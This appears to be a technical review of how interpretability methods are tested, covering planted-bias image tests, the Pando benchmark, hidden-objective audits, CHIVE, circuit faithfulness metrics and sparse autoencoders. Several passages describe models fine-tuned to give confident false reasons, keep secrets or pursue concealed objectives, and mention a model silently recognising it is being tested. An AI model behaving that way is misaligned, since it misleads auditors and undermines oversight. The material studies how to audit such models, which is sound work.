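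All four networks used the picture more than the caption to recognise cabs, even the one whose training captions were always correct. Anyone who assumed that reliable captions would bias a network would have marked a correct explanation wrong. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions used the picture more, and both their TCAV scores for the picture and their accuracy on pictures without captions were higher.

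This is good evidence for the method, though from only three classes and four networks. Accuracy without captions shows whether a network can classify the picture alone, but a network that can use either the picture or the caption might still follow the caption when the two disagree. Pictures with the wrong captions would have tested this. Gilpin and colleagues describe the experiment as a check for high activity along the caption's vector, but the TCAV score measures a slope, which is better evidence that the network uses the caption.

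Kim and colleagues also showed 50 people Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad heat maps from two of these networks and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were to each network. People answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The comparison with TCAV is a little unfair, because the participants had to interpret pictures, while TCAV gives a number for a named concept. TCAV also scores only the concepts that the user supplies, so someone had to think of testing the caption, whereas a heat map can draw attention to something that nobody suspected.

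A model that grades eye damage from diabetes, in which no one had planted a bias, often classified mild cases as moderate. TCAV indicated that aneurysms, a sign of a higher grade, had a relatively large influence on the "mild" class. After seeing this, a doctor said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for that class. The explanation fits the error, but confirming it would require changing how the model uses aneurysms and checking whether the error disappears.

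### Planted backgrounds and wrong labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of fault to find out which ones heat maps reveal. To create a background bias, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of backgrounds without animals correctly, so it had learned the bias.

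They compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two reference maps, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps. The first reference puts all the importance on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done so well in the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues, scored below 0.08. The second reference weights the background by the attributions for the same background without an animal. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this one, and VarGrad scored highest.

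Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can identify a background bias. This is fair for most of the methods, but the higher scores mainly show that a method's map of the background changes little when an animal appears in front of it. VarGrad's move from second-worst to best suggests that the choice of reference map affects the ranking more than the quality of the methods does.

The methods did worse on other faults, so an explainer that reveals one kind of fault may be useless for another. In one test, 10% of the training labels were wrong. For a given training picture, networks trained on the wrong label and the right label produced very similar maps, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps are unlikely to help anyone find mislabelled examples. Some methods that modify the gradient calculation also produced the same maps after the network's higher layers had been reset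 to random weights.

A heat map can also reveal a bias without helping people act on it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for a model with a background bias. Most testers noticed that the biased model's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly (1, 2 and 1), mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

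*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from such evaluations might not transfer to real situations and proposed a collection of carefully designed decoy datasets and faulty models. A large collection of this kind now exists for language models.

### Pando: hidden rules in language models

Language models create a new problem for planted tests because an auditor can ask them what they are doing. If the auditor also has a tool that reads the model's internals, success may be due to the model's answers alone. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark that controls what the model will reveal about itself.

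Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or flagging a policy violation. Each case has ten fields, five with two possible values and five numerical. The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree that tests between one and four of the fields. A rule of depth 3, for instance, might depend on whether oversight is low, whether logging is off and whether the estimated risk is above 70. They discarded and replaced any model that did not follow its rule with over 95% accuracy on held-out cases.

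In training, a third of the models learned to follow each decision with a truthful reason, such as "yes, because logging = Off". Another third learned to give a confident but false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. The rest learned to give only a decision.

An auditing agent then receives ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions, and may also receive one tool's output for those cases. GPT-5.1 writes a guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 other cases. The score is the share of these predictions that match the model's decisions, so the benchmark measures completeness to the model.

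Among the tools, gradient methods measure how strongly the decision responds to each field. One of them, RelP (relevance patching), modifies the gradient calculation to trace relevance back to the input. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict from its intermediate layers. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent the model's internal activity as a list of learned features with written descriptions, and circuit tracing links such features into a graph from input to output. The comparison method, prompting, starts the model's answer with its own decision and the word "because", then lets the model continue.

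| What the agent gets besides the ten decisions | Model gives no reasons | Truthful reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prompting | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

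When the models explained themselves truthfully, prompting did at least as well as every internal tool, though its lead over RelP was within the margin of error. When the models gave no reasons or false ones, the gradient methods added roughly three to five percentage points, and the other tools gave no reliable benefit. The false reasons misled the prompting agent, which mentioned the decoy fields in 21.8% of cases, compared with the 15.2% expected by chance.

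Prompting might have done even better with longer answers. The model could generate only ten tokens (words or parts of words), which probably cut off many reasons with several conditions.

### Finding the fields and predicting the decisions

The gains look much larger on the task of naming the fields that the rule uses. Zhong and colleagues score this with F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of the rule's fields that the agent names. For models that gave no reasons, RelP raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4% but raised prediction accuracy by only 4.7 points.

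The gap widens with more complicated rules. At depth 4, RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, while the accuracy of every agent stayed between about 57% and 61%. A depth-4 tree has 16 endpoints, each with its own answer, so ten labelled cases leave at least six endpoints without an example. An agent that knows all four fields still has to guess much of the rule. RelP's explanations are therefore fairly complete for someone who wants to know what a decision depends on, but much less complete for someone who needs to predict the decisions.

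Internal tools helped more when there was less behavioural evidence. With three labelled cases instead of ten, RelP's accuracy advantage grew to about ten points for models that gave no reasons or false ones.

### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on the benefit of any tool. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new case $X$, let $D$ be the labelled cases, let $V$ be any explanation that the model gives, and let $W$ be the tool's output. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor without the tool's output, and let $A_1$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has it. The two are related by

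$$A_0 \;\le\; A_1 \;\le\; A_0 + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output adds to what we already knew about the decision.

The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right side, suppose someone assigns probability $p$ to "yes" and guesses the more likely answer. They will be right with probability $\tfrac12 + |p-\tfrac12|$. If the tool changes $p$ to $p'$, their chance of success can rise by at most $|p'-p|$. By Pinsker's inequality, this change is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two distributions. The average divergence is the mutual information.

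The limit is useful when the mutual information is zero, as it is when a truthful explanation already determines every decision. No internal tool can then improve the predictions, however well it reads the model. Otherwise the limit is loose. A best-possible predictor could gain 4.7 points only if the tool supplied at least $2\times 0.047^2 \approx 0.0044$ nats per decision, which is less than a hundredth of a bit.

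GPT-5.1 is also not the best possible predictor, so a tool could help it without adding information, by drawing its attention to something already in the ten cases. One comparison method in *Pando* suggests that GPT-5.1 could have done better with those cases. Without using a language model or any access to internals, the method generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten cases, and predicts each new case by their vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, each time higher than GPT-5.1 given the same ten cases. When the models gave false reasons, it scored only 0.2 points below RelP.

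The voting method has an unfair advantage, because it is given the information that the rule is a shallow tree and GPT-5.1 is not. Still, its results suggest that some of the three to five points may come from better use of the labelled cases. The gradients' success at naming fields is better evidence that they supply new information. For models that gave no reasons, RelP's F1 was 78.4% and the voting method's was 68.0%.

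### Why most of the tools failed

Zhong and colleagues examined why each tool's importance scores for five fields in the car-buying models varied. Whether the hidden rule used a field accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, on top of the effects of which field it was and what value it had. It accounted for 19% with the plain gradient and about 2% with a version of the logit lens. In the logit lens scores, 47% of the variation depended on which field was being scored.

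The SAE features had the same problem. In one SAE method, features whose descriptions mentioned the car's condition appeared about 110 times on average when the rule ignored condition and about 123 times when the rule used it. Features that mentioned colour appeared in neither case. A list of these features shows that the model has processed an advertisement for a used car, but not which attributes determine the sale.

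This convincingly explains why the agents got so little help, but it doesn't show that the SAE features lack the information. The scores counted features by their written descriptions, so a feature that tracked the decision would not have counted if its description was about something else. When the model bought a car because it was used, for example, the top features in the last layer had descriptions such as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The problem could be in the features, the descriptions or both. The SAEs were also trained on the original Gemma model, before fine-tuning. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which should keep the models closer to the original, did not help.

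A lack of effort in using the tools probably doesn't explain these results. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving the auditing agent. Claude Code tried 78 versions, and the best beat RelP by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error. It found no new source of information in SAE features, attention weights or hidden states.

### Models with hidden objectives

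Other planted tests have given more encouraging results. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) asked auditors to identify the concealed objective that a model had been fine-tuned to pursue. Later audits have used models with implanted habits or secret knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, count these among the studies in which tools that read internal activity clearly helped.

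They think much of this success comes from how the researchers made the models. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow behaviour tends to leave traces of that behaviour in its internal activity, even when the conversation is about something else. One such model is trained to keep a particular word secret. A successful way to find the word is to list the concepts active at the start of the model's reply and pick out those that appear nowhere in the conversation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, similar strategies work on the models from the hidden-objective audit.

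Zhong and colleagues have a different objection to these audits. Most of the audits neither control whether the model will explain itself nor limit the number of questions, so the auditor can often learn the secret by asking the model. In that case, a tool may deserve less credit than it receives.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test tools on behaviours that models had acquired in ordinary training. Their pipeline, CHIVE, generates 30 responses from a model to each prompt in a large collection, mostly taken from real conversations. A second model flags unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt, typically 10 to 15 times, to test which edits change how often the behaviour occurs.

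In one example, Gemma-3-27B described a short piece of code. The function `randomNum(max, min)` adds `min` to a random whole number below `max`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. The model gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were renamed `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names caused most of the errors.

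These experiments supply questions with known answers. A predictor sees the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, the test includes only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. The predictor can also query one of three tools up to five times: a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which lists the active features; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes internal activity in words; or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about that activity.

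The table gives each predictor's score on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen effective edit above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
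| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools didn't help on a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Neither more queries nor an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the prompts and settings made a difference.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that the edit changed, but almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only three. Most of the other clues repeated what the predictor could already see in the conversation.

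Sometimes the descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus 4.8 concluded that Gemma had picked one from memory and that changing the default would make no difference. But changing it eliminated the behaviour.

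Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, without the tool's findings, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they suggest that thinking of the right hypothesis is often easier than choosing between hypotheses. If so, a tool that is better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them may help mainly with the easier task.

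### The case for a proxy

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by making the edit and seeing what happens. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but argue that it is largely unavoidable, because tools are most valuable when nothing else can check their answers. Anthropic, for instance, has used them to investigate whether a model recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. If researchers could score a tool's answer to such a question, they would already have another way to answer it. So they have to test tools on similar questions with known answers, and treat failure on those as a bad sign for the harder cases.

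For the same reason, the predictors could read the model's internals but not change them or the prompt, since doing so would amount to running the experiment that gives the answer. Some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them, so the best achievable score is unknown.

Every test of this kind is therefore a substitute task, and its value depends on how closely its questions resemble the ones users can't check. In CHIVE, the causes are features of the prompt, which the predictor can already read, so failure there is weaker evidence about causes that never appear in the text, such as a concealed objective.

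### From planted cases to natural ones

Some results suggest that planted tests make a method look better than it is. Hase and Potts (2026), cited by Karvonen and colleagues, trained language models to give more faithful reasons. Their method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but only two points on more general benchmark questions. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a finding that audit results for fine-tuned models depend strongly on how the researchers trained the models.

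Zhong and colleagues argue that failures on planted rules carry over to real audits more safely than successes do. If most tools fail on simple rules about clearly labelled fields, they are unlikely to work in real audits, which are harder. This seems plausible, but fine-tuning may store a planted rule in a form that SAEs trained on the original model describe badly, while the same SAEs might describe a behaviour from the original training well. CHIVE tested natural behaviours and also found no benefit from SAEs, which weakens this objection.

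Whether someone planted the behaviour may matter less than where its cause lies. The rules in *Pando* were planted, but the fields they use appear in every case, so there is no out-of-place concept for a tool to detect. Most natural behaviours in CHIVE also lack such a concept. In both, the auditor has to work out which of several visible features drives the output, and tools that list what is active in the model gave little help. These tools do better at finding a secret word or objective, where the auditor only has to notice something that doesn't belong.

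On this reading, a tool's success on a model with a hidden objective is evidence that it can find concealed content, but weak evidence that it can identify causes. Investigating whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test requires both abilities. A tool might show that the idea of a test was active even though the model would have behaved the same way without it.

Gradient methods were the only internal tools that reliably helped in *Pando*. They measure how the output responds to each part of the input, which is closer to answering a causal question. CHIVE did not include them, so it is unknown whether their advantage extends to natural behaviours.

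## Circuits in language models: testing an explanation of one behaviour

Researchers who study circuits change a model's internals, which CHIVE's predictors could not do. A circuit is a small subset of a network's components and connections that is thought to produce one behaviour, and the basic test is to switch off everything else and see whether the behaviour remains. This test combines the two ways of judging an explanation, because it compares the circuit with the full model, as a fidelity test does, but only on one task and usually on prompts made from a few templates. A perfect score is therefore no evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

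### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the most studied circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the other name. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

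GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to later ones. The circuit consists of 26 of them and works in roughly three steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this signal to steer the "name mover" heads away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal along one path with the signal from a sentence containing different names, and kept the heads whose replacement changed the logit difference most. When they then knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had taken over the copying, and they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They suspect that the backups exist because training randomly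 disabled parts of the network, which favours redundancy.

### Switching off the rest of the model

Ablation means replacing a component's activity with a neutral or unrelated value. The simplest value is zero, but later components may depend on the usual average activity, so using zero can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average activity over a set of prompts. Resample ablation uses its activity on a different prompt.

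Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, taking the averages over sentences that follow the same templates but contain three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name should come next, but remove the information about which names appeared and which one was repeated.

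### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is working normally, and $F(M)$ the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if $|F(M)-F(C)|$ is small. For their circuit of 26 heads, the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's average of 3.56.

A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical pathways and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. To catch such omissions, the completeness test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the model, and checks that the two remain similar. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

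$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, removing the known pathway leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model continues to work through the other.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The scores were small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for bad subsets by adding one head at a time, they found scores as high as 3.09, nearly as large as the behaviour itself. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the subsets had in common.

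The third test, minimality, looks for unnecessary heads. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|.$$

The set $K$ is needed because a backup head may have little effect until the name movers are removed. Every head in the circuit passed with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

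Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the "negative" heads, which push against the right answer. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But random knockouts damaged it much more than they damaged the model, which showed that it was less complete. Anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have preferred it to the 26-head circuit.

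### The ratios in current use

Many researchers now report two ratios instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them as

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average score on the task and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. The ideal faithfulness is 1. The ideal completeness is 0, despite the name, because nothing useful should remain once the circuit is gone.

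Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0, the circuit alone 3.6 and the remainder alone 1.2. Faithfulness is 3.6/4.0 = 0.9 and the completeness score is 1.2/4.0 = 0.3. The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour but omits part of the mechanism, since the components outside it can still produce 30% of the behaviour. The two ratios sum to 1.2 instead of 1 because some of the performance can come from either the circuit or the remainder, as with name movers and their backups.

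The newer completeness score is one case of Wang and colleagues' test. If $K$ is the whole circuit, their incompleteness score is $|m(\varnothing)-m(M\setminus C)|$, which is 1.2 here, and dividing by 4.0 gives 0.3. The newer score takes much less computation than searching through subsets, but it can miss the problem that the backup heads illustrate, for example when a circuit contains the name movers and the heads that detect the repeated name but omits backups that need the detectors' signal.

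| What the researcher removes | Model's score | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The whole circuit | 0 | 0 |
| Only the name movers | 3.8 | 0 |

The first two rows give a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0, which are both perfect scores. Only the third row, which neither ratio uses, shows that the circuit lacks the backups.

A fairly high faithfulness ratio can also accompany the wrong answer. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied how the language model Gemma-2 9B continues the pattern "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the expected answer is 7. Their measure is the logit for 6 minus the logit for 7. It averaged 7.17 on prompts with normal sums, −1.26 on the altered prompts, and 0.56 on the altered prompts with only the circuit's 18 heads working. They used the normal prompts as the baseline, so the circuit's faithfulness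 is

$$\frac{7.17-0.56}{7.17-(-1.26)}=78.4\%.$$

But 0.56 is positive, so on average the circuit still favours 6. It doesn't favour 7 on average until faithfulness passes 85%. Ye and colleagues raised faithfulness to 89% by adding six heads, which they found by trying the remaining heads one at a time. Adding a seventh reduced it to 82%.

### How the ablation method changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in designing an ablation test, including which components to replace, what to replace them with, and at which words to replace them. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same choices. They then retested the indirect-object circuit in different ways.

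| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections (edges) instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% at the circuit's own word positions |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Ablate at every word position | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the mean | Higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

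A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because testing edges at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

The result in the last row of the table is mostly an effect of how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3.4 and 0.5. Dividing the averages gives 95%, but averaging the two percentages, 85% and 500%, gives 293%. Miller and colleagues saw individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero on those prompts. These outliers can't explain all the variation, however. Scores for the middle half of the prompts also spread over as much as 50 percentage points, so the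 circuit matches the model better on average than it does on many individual prompts.

Other differences reflect what the researcher counts as part of the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network, compiled from a known program, that reports what fraction of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to fail on this network because they used resampling but were judged against a circuit that assumed zero ablation. All three performed perfectly when judged against a circuit defined using resampling.

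The ablation therefore sets what the researcher compares the behaviour with, as the baseline does in feature attribution. For the indirect-object task, a circuit tested with zero ablation has to include the decision to output a name. Mean ablation leaves that decision in place, so the circuit only has to cover how the model picks the right name. Both tests are reasonable, but a faithfulness score from one can't replace a score from the other.

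### Circuits made of neurons

Attention heads are large components, and one head may do several jobs. Researchers who wanted finer circuits mostly used SAE features, because they believed a circuit of ordinary neurons would be too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues dispute this. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where "The parents" should be followed by "are" and "The parent" by "is". They chose neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence types, and measured the two ratios on 40 other pairs.

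About 200 neurons were enough to match the SAE features, with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues achieved this improvement partly by measuring each neuron before its layer mixes it with the others, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller than those built from the layer's outputs. The rest of the improvement came from ranking neurons with RelP, the gradient method that did best in *Pando*, instead of Integrated Gradients. Neurons also have the advantage of being the model's own parts, while learned features only approximate its activity and leave an error that no one can interpret.

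The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. They belong to the network's MLPs, the layers that process each word between rounds of attention, and the attention heads work normally during the test. Wang and colleagues did the reverse, ablating heads and leaving the MLPs intact. When they knocked out every MLP after the first, GPT-2 could no longer do the task. A faithfulness score covers only the kinds of component the researcher ablated, so neither result shows that the identified neurons or heads are enough on their own to produce the behaviour.

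### Different circuits for one mechanism

A circuit may also be one of many that would have passed the test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy a sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D". They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran an automatic search three times for each of these five sets in five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and found 75 circuits.

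The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, but these differences do not show that the models process rare and common words differently. The connections found for one band also helped on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between bands made no reliable difference. Even repeated searches on the same band found different circuits.

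Redundancy probably explains this. If either of two connections can carry a signal, a search that deletes whatever seems least important will drop one of them, and a slight difference in the inputs can determine which. The two internal units in the earlier example, which copy the same input, are redundant in the same way. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules. The tests could still have missed small effects in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a single component.

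They also found that a common shortcut in testing can hide a bad circuit. An automatic search selects particular edges, but many researchers then keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected. If the search picks one of a head's 50 outgoing edges, the test restores the other 49. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Testing edges would therefore have lowered the score here, but it had raised the score on the indirect-object circuit, so the size and direction of the error are hard to guess. In both cases, if the explanation names edges, the test should keep only those edges.

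### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) explains a model's output on one prompt at a time. Its attribution graphs show how learned features influence each other and the output. The researchers draw these graphs from a "replacement model" instead of the original. To build it, they took an 18-layer language model and replaced its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs' outputs using sparse features that are easier to interpret.

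Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add error terms for each prompt, equal to the difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitated ones. They also freeze the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple weight, and the replacement model gives exactly the original output. This agreement is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would guarantee it with any features.

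The graph's completeness score is the average share of each node's incoming influence that comes from features and input words instead of error terms, with more weight given to nodes that matter more to the output. Suppose the output node has weight 1 and receives 80% of its influence from features, while a feature with weight 0.5 receives 60% from other features and words. The score is (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6)/1.5, or about 0.73. A higher score is better, unlike with Arora and colleagues' ratio, and calculating it involves no ablation. The score shows how much of the traced influence has a readable source, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether changing those features in the original model has the predicted effect.

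GPT-2 gets the indirect-object task right because some heads redirect the attention of others from John to Mary, and freezing attention leaves this step out. A graph with frozen attention could show "Mary" travelling to the output, but not why the model picked that name. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which released the method for open models, accordingly says that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps. In *Pando*, circuit tracing did not reliably help auditors predict decisions.

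There is some evidence that such findings don't depend on the transcoder. Arora and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small groups of Llama's own neurons that represented the step from city to state, and changing these neurons' activity changed the answer.

### Do circuits explain behaviour on other prompts?

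Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 finds the right name by eliminating the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that mentions Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands over the milk. GPT-2 then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

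This is good evidence that detecting repetition matters outside the original templates. But the circuit predicted only that errors would become more common, not how common, and Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these prompts without it. The heads that suppress John also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis does not cover. Wang and colleagues measured the full model on these passages, so the result doesn't show that the circuit alone would behave the same way.

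Later work suggests that it often might not. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs. They also cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families. An average of 87% may therefore include both prompts that the circuit explains well and prompts that need a different circuit.

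Ye and colleagues tested whether part of their arithmetic circuit matters on other tasks. Disabling six of its heads reduced accuracy on the "1+1=3" pattern from 86% to zero, and the model went back to giving ordinary sums. Disabling six random heads had little effect. The six circuit heads also mattered for adding two to each sum, for choosing the letter after the right answer in a multiple-choice test, for a cipher that shifts letters, and for addition in base 8. However, the model still got some multiple-choice and cipher answers right without them, so other components must contribute to those tasks.

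The base-8 results show how a circuit can be useful beyond the prompts used to find it. Gemma seems to add in base 10 first and then adjust the digits, for example turning 48 into 50 for 13 + 35. With the six heads disabled, it adjusted none of 300 sums. With them working, it changed both digits correctly in only 16% of the sums where both needed changing, and changed a digit in 7% of the sums that needed no change. The heads help to explain why the model gets some base-8 sums right and many wrong, though Ye and colleagues did not test whether the circuit alone would reproduce those errors.

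## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction scores against practical tasks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes all the activity in one layer of a model using features that researchers can apply to any behaviour, whereas a circuit explains only one behaviour. Researchers usually score an SAE by how accurately it reproduces that activity, which measures a kind of completeness relative to the model. In 2025, several teams tested whether SAEs also help with practical tasks, and mostly found that simpler methods did better.

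### How an SAE learns its features

At each layer, a language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. In Gemma-2-2B the list has 2,304 numbers, and a single number seldom has a clear meaning. An SAE rewrites the list $x$ as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form as

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D.$$

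The numbers in $h$ are the strengths of the features, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of $W_D$ is one feature's direction in the layer's space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. It penalizes the use of many features at once. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of features, of which 20 to 200 are active on an average word. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, but name the features after training by looking at the text that activates them.

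Accurate reconstruction means little without sparsity. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, can reproduce the activity perfectly with 2,304 directions, but nearly all of them are active on every word, so the description is as long as the original. Even reconstruction and sparsity together aren't enough, because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly using one feature at a time, by giving every pattern of activity its own feature.

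The sparsity penalty can also produce misleading features. Suppose a model represents a pig as the sum of a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction, at right angles and each of length 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two active features, with a total strength of 2. If its pig feature points along the sum of the two directions instead, that feature alone gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41. The mammal feature is then inactive on pigs. Researchers call this problem "feature absorption". Sparsity improves and reconstruction is unchanged, but anyone who uses the mammal feature to detect mammals will miss the pigs.

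### Loss recovered

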